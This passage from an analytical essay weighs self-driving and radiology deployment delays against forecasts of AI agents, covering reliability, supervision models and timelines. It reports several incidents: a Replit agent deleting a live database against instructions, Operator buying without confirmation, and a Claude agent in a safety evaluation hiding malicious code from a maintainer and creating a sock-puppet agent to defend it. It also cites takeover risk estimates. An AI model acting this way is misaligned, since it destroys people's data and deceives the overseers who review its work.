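But METR's own descriptions suggest we should expect a gap in this direction. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents did worse on messier tasks. Their success rates also dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result, not just whether it passed the automatic tests. This is distribution shift again, from tidy tasks to the ones people have at work.

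Programmers' output is a further check on reliability, because it depends on everything that happens after an agent has written the code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. With a 180% increase in coding activity, each release took about twice as much of it as before.

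Errors in the code could explain part of this, since someone has to find and fix them. Another possible cause is that reviewing code, deciding what a product should do and testing it with users don't get faster when the code is written sooner. The study's totals can't separate these causes, but they show that multiplying the output of one step raised the output of the whole process by much less. Similarly, software that reads scans takes over only part of a radiologist's job.

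### Coding, customer service and computer use

Agents can also be scored on the features that distinguish driving from dictation. The scores below are again judgements and assume the agent works unattended unless stated otherwise. Computer use means operating a browser or desktop through the screen, as a person would.

| Task | Many rare situations | Costly failures | Slow proof |
|---|---|---|---|
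| Coding, with tests and human review | Medium: every program is different, but code doesn't react to the agent | Low: a programmer can reject or undo a change before release | Medium: tests expose many errors at once, but security flaws can stay hidden for years |
| Coding, with direct access to live systems | Medium: the same variety of programs, plus live data that changes | High: one command can destroy data that a company needs | Medium: a crash is obvious, but corrupted data may not be |
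| Customer service | Medium: a company can limit what the agent handles, but customers react and phrase requests in any way | Medium: staff can take hard cases, but wrong refunds and advice take effect at once | Medium: customers complain when they lose money, and rarely when they gain it |
| Computer use | High: websites differ, change without notice and respond to each click | Medium to high: purchases and sent messages are hard to undo, but the agent can ask first | Medium: users see the final result, but may miss a wrong setting on the way |

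Coding with review has the lowest scores, and agents have spread furthest there. Rabanser and colleagues give the same explanation, that a person who checks each suggestion makes up for an unreliable assistant. The two coding rows may use the same model and differ mainly in how much harm a failure does. In 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

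Customer-service agents have no such reviewer. A chatbot run by New York City gave businesses illegal advice, and a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot misinformed a customer about fares. These systems are old, and the number of conversations that went well is unknown, so the cases are weak evidence about failure rates. They are examples of harms that an average success rate doesn't reflect.

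Companies can reduce those costs by having agents pass doubtful cases to staff, as banks did with cheques. For this to work, an agent must report lower confidence on the tasks it is more likely to fail. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't show which tasks to check. Recent models have become better at separating their successes from their failures on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest were worse than their predecessors. Passing doubtful cases to staff should therefore work better for airline bookings than for open-ended research on the web.

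Of the four, computer use has the largest number of rare situations, and its main protection is asking the user before each important step. This protection failed in 2025, when OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, bought something without the required confirmation. Results from coding are a poor guide to how soon such agents will work unattended. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended time horizons to other tasks, including computer use and self-driving. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but different absolute horizons, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

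## What the perception cases imply for forecasts of transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Many forecasts of when it will arrive extend trends in agents' benchmark results, especially the trend in METR's chart of time horizons. People often share that chart to suggest AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

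Forecasters once used perception scores to predict when driverless cars would arrive in much the same way, so agents may face a similar delay. In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, Lee (2025) compared the mood in the AI industry to that of the self-driving industry in 2018. That May, Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 of its minivans. Waymo's recalls in November 2026 each covered 4,488 vehicles.

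### The argument by analogy

The case for expecting a delay needs four premises:

- A. Perception systems took a decade or more to get from high scores to reliable use.
- B. Agents' tasks share the features that caused that delay.
- C. AI can't transform the economy until it works reliably without supervision.
- D. Faster progress won't shorten the delay.

If all four are true, dates based on benchmark trends are too early. The argument doesn't show by how much, because the delay varied widely from one perception task to another.

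### How long the delay was

Driving is the best evidence for a delay of a decade or more. Karpathy took his flawless Waymo ride around 2014, and twelve years later the service still covers only some cities. He objects even to saying that self-driving took a decade, because he won't consider it finished until it works at a scale where people don't need a driving licence.

Christiano drew a similar lesson in July 2023, after losing his bets on robotaxis. He wrote that there is a big gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough", and that people who only glance at academic benchmarks will underestimate it. He expected the same gap throughout machine learning, but was very unsure how long it would take to close.

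Some other perception systems came into use with little or no delay. People were dictating messages before any system matched professional transcribers, and banks were using neural networks to read cheques within a few years of the first good test results. The long delays were in tasks where errors do serious harm and are hard to catch in time. A forecaster who uses driving as the model for agents is therefore largely assuming a long delay from the start.

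### Whether agents' work resembles driving

Karpathy thinks production software, meaning programs that many people depend on, is as unforgiving of mistakes as driving. One error can leak millions of people's personal data, and he called the possible damage "almost unbounded". He made an exception for "vibe coding", in which people let a model write a program and hardly look at the code.

Patel restated this as a failure rate. He said that human drivers make a mistake about once every seven years, and that holding a coding agent to that standard would make it much harder to release. Agents also get through the work faster. Seven years of full-time work is about 14,000 hours, so a company running 1,000 agents at human speed would have one such mistake about every 14 hours.

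Christiano thought in 2023 that most jobs are unlike driving. Software engineers write tests and think about their code rather than making a long series of snap decisions they can't check. He added that the exceptional moments in such jobs are more often opportunities to take than mistakes to avoid. Karpathy and Christiano are partly describing different stages of the job. An engineer can catch mistakes while code is still a draft, but a flaw in released software can do harm at once.

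If large models already supply much of the necessary common sense, as Patel suggested, moving an agent into a new line of work might be like moving a self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. But Karpathy pointed out that driving is only one of thousands of things people do, and that general software engineering is much broader.

Karpathy agreed that agents are cheaper to copy, since another copy needs only computing power, while each additional robotaxi requires another car. He said that "bits are a million times easier" than anything physical. A car also has to react almost instantly, which limits the size of the model it can use. Agents doing office work can respond more slowly, though he expected speed to matter there too once companies run them on a large scale.

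A service can also seem to need less human help than it does. Karpathy suspects that robotaxis rely on remote staff more than passengers realise, though he said he knew nothing specific about Waymo. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) gives a better-documented example, in which Waymo uses an app called Honk to pay people around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a customer left open. Brooks marks some of his forecasts as neither right nor wrong because a technology seems to work by itself while undisclosed people help it. Companies that sell agents could rely on hidden staff in the same way, which would lead forecasters to predict that agents will work unsupervised sooner than they actually will.

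The resemblance to driving also depends on how easily someone can check the work. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. According to Newsroom America, it is harder to apply to tasks where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as choosing a research direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that models still fall short on open-ended tasks. Such tasks have the same slow, unclear feedback that made chest X-ray software hard to evaluate.

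### What agents can do under supervision

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them and getting people to adopt those products. They expect the economic effects to take decades because organisations have to change how they work, as factories did when they switched to electric motors, and are slow to adopt new technology where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, progress on benchmarks speeds up only the first stage.

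Supervision is another limit, because an agent that needs constant checking still takes up a person's time. Brooks argues, for example, that how often humans have to intervene will determine whether robotaxis are profitable.

A simple model shows how much a supervised agent can raise a person's productivity. Suppose a task takes a person *H* hours. An agent attempts it first and succeeds with probability *p*. The person spends *r* hours reviewing the result and redoes the task if the result is wrong. The expected human time is *r* + (1 − *p*)*H*, so each hour of human work produces *H*/(*r* + (1 − *p*)*H*) times as much as it would without the agent. The table assumes an eight-hour task and a one-hour review.

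| Agent's success rate | Human hours per task | Increase in output per human hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 1.6 times |
| 80% | 2.6 | 3.1 times |
| 90% | 1.8 | 4.4 times |
| 99% | 1.08 | 7.4 times |
| 99.9% | 1.01 | 7.9 times |

Raising an agent's reliability from 99% to 99.9% saves very little time, because the person working with it already spends nearly all their time on review. The improvement is valuable only if it lets people shorten or skip the review. Agents can therefore have large effects well before they are reliable enough to work alone, provided that reviewing a task takes much less time than doing it.

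The model also assumes that reviewers catch every error, but supervision is a weak safeguard when an agent hides what it has done. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports an example that Christiano gave in a November 2026 lecture. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, hid the evidence from the project's maintainer, and created a second agent that posed as a user and defended the code.

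### AI research as a test case

AI research is the most important test of premise C, because agents that speed it up could help build better agents. AI research also avoids many of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, since an AI company can use its own agents without having to persuade customers or regulators.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic stated in its 2026 filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI. Anthropic considers the threshold met when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

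According to Cotra's summary, the main finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI.

Cotra calculated how much faster researchers must be working to double the overall pace of progress, which comes from more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast, and she assumes two to three times as fast to allow for uncertainty. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour, so doubling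 the rate takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raised her estimate to about ten times because good ideas get harder to find, and Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelve times.

Under the model of supervised work above, a tenfold gain would mean that people could spend only 48 minutes on each eight-hour task, including review and rework. That seems possible for well-tested code but hard to believe for research as a whole. But the model covers only tasks that people would have done anyway, and agents may also run experiments that nobody would have had time for.

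If METR is even roughly right, agents that still often fail have greatly accelerated research at one company, which is evidence against premise C. But Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR found most informative, and much of that material had several plausible interpretations. METR also reported the acceleration on an internal index of benchmark scores, so the finding doesn't show that reliability in ordinary use is improving twice as fast.

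Agents have done much worse when they had to come up with the ideas themselves. According to Newsroom America, METR had models design new AI evaluations in its November 2026 tests because such work matters for automating AI research, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

Unlike the last errors of a self-driving car, these failures come from a missing ability. If a model never designs a useful evaluation, making it more consistent wouldn't help. Work that depends on judgement also takes longer to review than code that software can test, which increases the review time *r*.

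Models therefore don't seem to need extremely high reliability to do AI research under human review. To replace the researchers, they would need better judgement as well as fewer errors, and the perception cases are little help in predicting when models will have that judgement.

### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published one of the shortest current timelines in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, even the most bullish of them gave a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029. They changed their forecasts mainly because of METR's report.

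The group's record is mixed. Its AI 2027 scenario, published in 2025, was somewhat too fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress in 2025 had reached about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a preliminary update in July 2026 raised the figure to 75%. Other forecasts were too slow. In January 2026, Cotra expected the longest 50% horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already halfway there, and she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

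Christiano has also moved towards shorter timelines. In 2023 he gave a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would have as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. He noted that the AI researchers he most respected thought 30% was too low, whereas people working on self-driving had thought his estimates for that technology were too high.

In *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano told Patel that the chance of superintelligence within a year is about one in three if development continues at its current pace. He also put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that by a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals control what happens on Earth and people can't stop them. Christiano had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's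 human extinction warning* (2026). His main short-term worry is that AI development is becoming automated.

These are personal judgements, and the later ones depend heavily on the automation of AI research. But someone who has lost bets by expecting robotaxis too soon presumably knows the argument from self-driving well. That argument also has little bearing on the risk of a takeover. Unreliability can keep a product off the market, but it doesn't stop a developer from building a dangerous system, and an agent is more dangerous if it sometimes ignores its instructions.

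### Whether faster progress shortens the delay

Agents are improving faster than self-driving cars did. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. If its chance of failing per minute is constant, adding a nine to its reliability on tasks of a fixed length, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, requires a horizon about ten times as long, or 3.3 doublings.

ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with a historical figure of 210 days. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, used 4 to 4.5 months. At four months per doubling, each nine takes 13 months, and at seven months it takes 23. Google's cars took about 43 months per nine. If the hazard declines as it does in Ord's typical Weibull curve, each nine takes 22 to 39 months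 instead, and much of the advantage over driving disappears.

Running many copies of an agent also makes it quicker to show that the agent is reliable. To show with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than one task in 1,000, a company needs about 3,000 independent tasks without a failure. A thousand copies could attempt 3,000 day-long tasks in three days. But if a person needs an hour to check each result, the checking takes 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work. It takes even longer if the outcome is slow to appear, as with a hidden security flaw.

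Agents may be improving more slowly in real work than on benchmarks. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than in extrapolations of METR's trend. This is only four months of data from one company, but if the pattern continues, the gap between benchmark scores and performance in real work will widen as scores rise.

Progress on the benchmarks could also slow. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in the coming years, which would slow progress unless automated research makes up for it. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR has seen no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic.

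Institutions probably won't speed up nearly as much. Brooks argues that research, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change move at different speeds, and that people often assume they move together. Karpathy likewise expects law, insurance and public opinion to affect agents. Protesters put traffic cones on Waymos to stop them, and he asked what the equivalent would be for agents.

Premise D is therefore partly right. Faster progress should shorten the technical part of the delay, and copying should shorten the time needed for proof when results are easy to check. Neither does much to shorten the time hospitals, courts or insurers take to change their rules.

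### A worked forecast

One estimate of the delay is the time between an agent completing half of the tasks of some length and its successors completing 99.9% of them. If an agent is equally likely to fail at each moment of a task (a constant hazard), the task length it can complete 99.9% of the time is ln 0.999/ln 0.5, or about 1/693, of the length it can complete half the time. That length therefore has to double log₂ 693 ≈ 9.4 times, which takes about 38 months at four months per doubling and 66 months at seven.

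The estimated delay between agents completing 50% of tasks and completing 99.9% of them is the same for tasks of any length. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, meaning it could complete about half of the tasks that take people that long. On this estimate, agents would complete 99.9% of 12-hour tasks sometime between spring 2029 and summer 2031.

The table adds two other curves that fit METR's data about equally well. The logistic row uses the slope that METR estimated for GPT-5.

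| How success falls with task length | Target | Doublings needed | Months at four per doubling | Months at seven per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 99% | 6.1 | 24 | 43 |
| Constant hazard | 99.9% | 9.4 | 38 | 66 |
| Logistic | 99% | 8.1 | 33 | 57 |
| Logistic | 99.9% | 12.2 | 49 | 86 |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 99% | 10.2 | 41 | 71 |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 99.9% | 15.7 | 63 | 110 |

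The required success rate matters as much as the choice of curve. If a person reviews the work and an 80% success rate is enough, a constant hazard implies a delay of only 7 to 11 months. The delay is longer if the agent must handle messy real tasks. Naam's estimate that benchmark horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal ones implies five more doublings, or another 20 to 35 months.

Acceleration has the opposite effect. If the doubling time starts at four months and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the 9.4 doublings take about 25 months instead of 38.

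The same benchmark trend gives a delay of 7 months to 12 years, depending on the curve, the doubling time, the required success rate and how closely the work resembles the benchmark. None of these figures includes time for regulation or for companies to reorganise.

The calculation also treats every doubling as equally hard. Fithian found that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, so nobody can say how much better one model is than another. Dates based on doublings are therefore less precise than they look.

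Forecasters of AI research automation usually set their target at a moderate success rate on very long tasks instead. In April 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that a company could do without human software engineers once its agents had an 80% horizon of one year, down from his earlier estimate of three years. This requirement is stricter than it seems, because under a constant hazard an agent that completes 80% of year-long tasks (about 2,000 working hours) would also complete 99.9% of nine-hour tasks. Under the Weibull curve, the same agent's 99.9% horizon would be only 15 minutes.

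Growing from Opus 4.6's one hour to one year would take the 80% time horizon about 11 doublings, or 44 months at four months each. It would then reach one year in late 2029. Kokotajlo's median date in April was mid-2028, so he must have expected the trend to accelerate. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that it was unclear what time horizon full automation of coding requires, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much agents speed up software engineers, which directly measures usefulness under supervision.

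### Rules for forecasters

Many of the forecasts about driverless cars and radiology were hard to score because they left out conditions that could change the date by years. A forecast about agents should specify at least four things:

1. The failure rate. "Agents will do accounting" could mean 80% of tasks or 99.99%. The forecast should give the rate per task, the length of the tasks and which errors count as failures.
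2. The domain. Success on self-contained coding tasks doesn't imply success on a company's own messy code, and neither says much about work that depends on judgement. The forecast should state which customers, software and kinds of request the agent will handle.
3. The supervision. A forecaster should say whether a person reviews each result, takes over difficult cases or only audits a sample, and how much human time all of this takes.
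4. The evidence required. A company's own experience may be enough for an internal tool, while an insurer or regulator may want trials with independent checks. The forecast should allow time for collecting that evidence.

For example, someone might predict that by the end of 2028 a large airline will let AI agents change bookings without staff reading the conversations, and that fewer than one conversation in 1,000 will end in a wrong charge. An outside auditor could test the predicted error rate by checking a random sample of 3,000 conversations. If none had a wrong charge, the rate would be below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The forecaster would also have to specify whether the prediction would still count as correct if the airline passed 30% of conversations to staff.

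Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' forecast for 2027 already meets some of these conditions. It specifies a domain (AI research) and rules out human researchers. It gives no failure rate, but a company that chose to do without its researchers would show that it considered the rate low enough. The forecast is weakest on evidence, because a company can keep both its researchers and its agents, and outsiders may never learn which it would rather give up.
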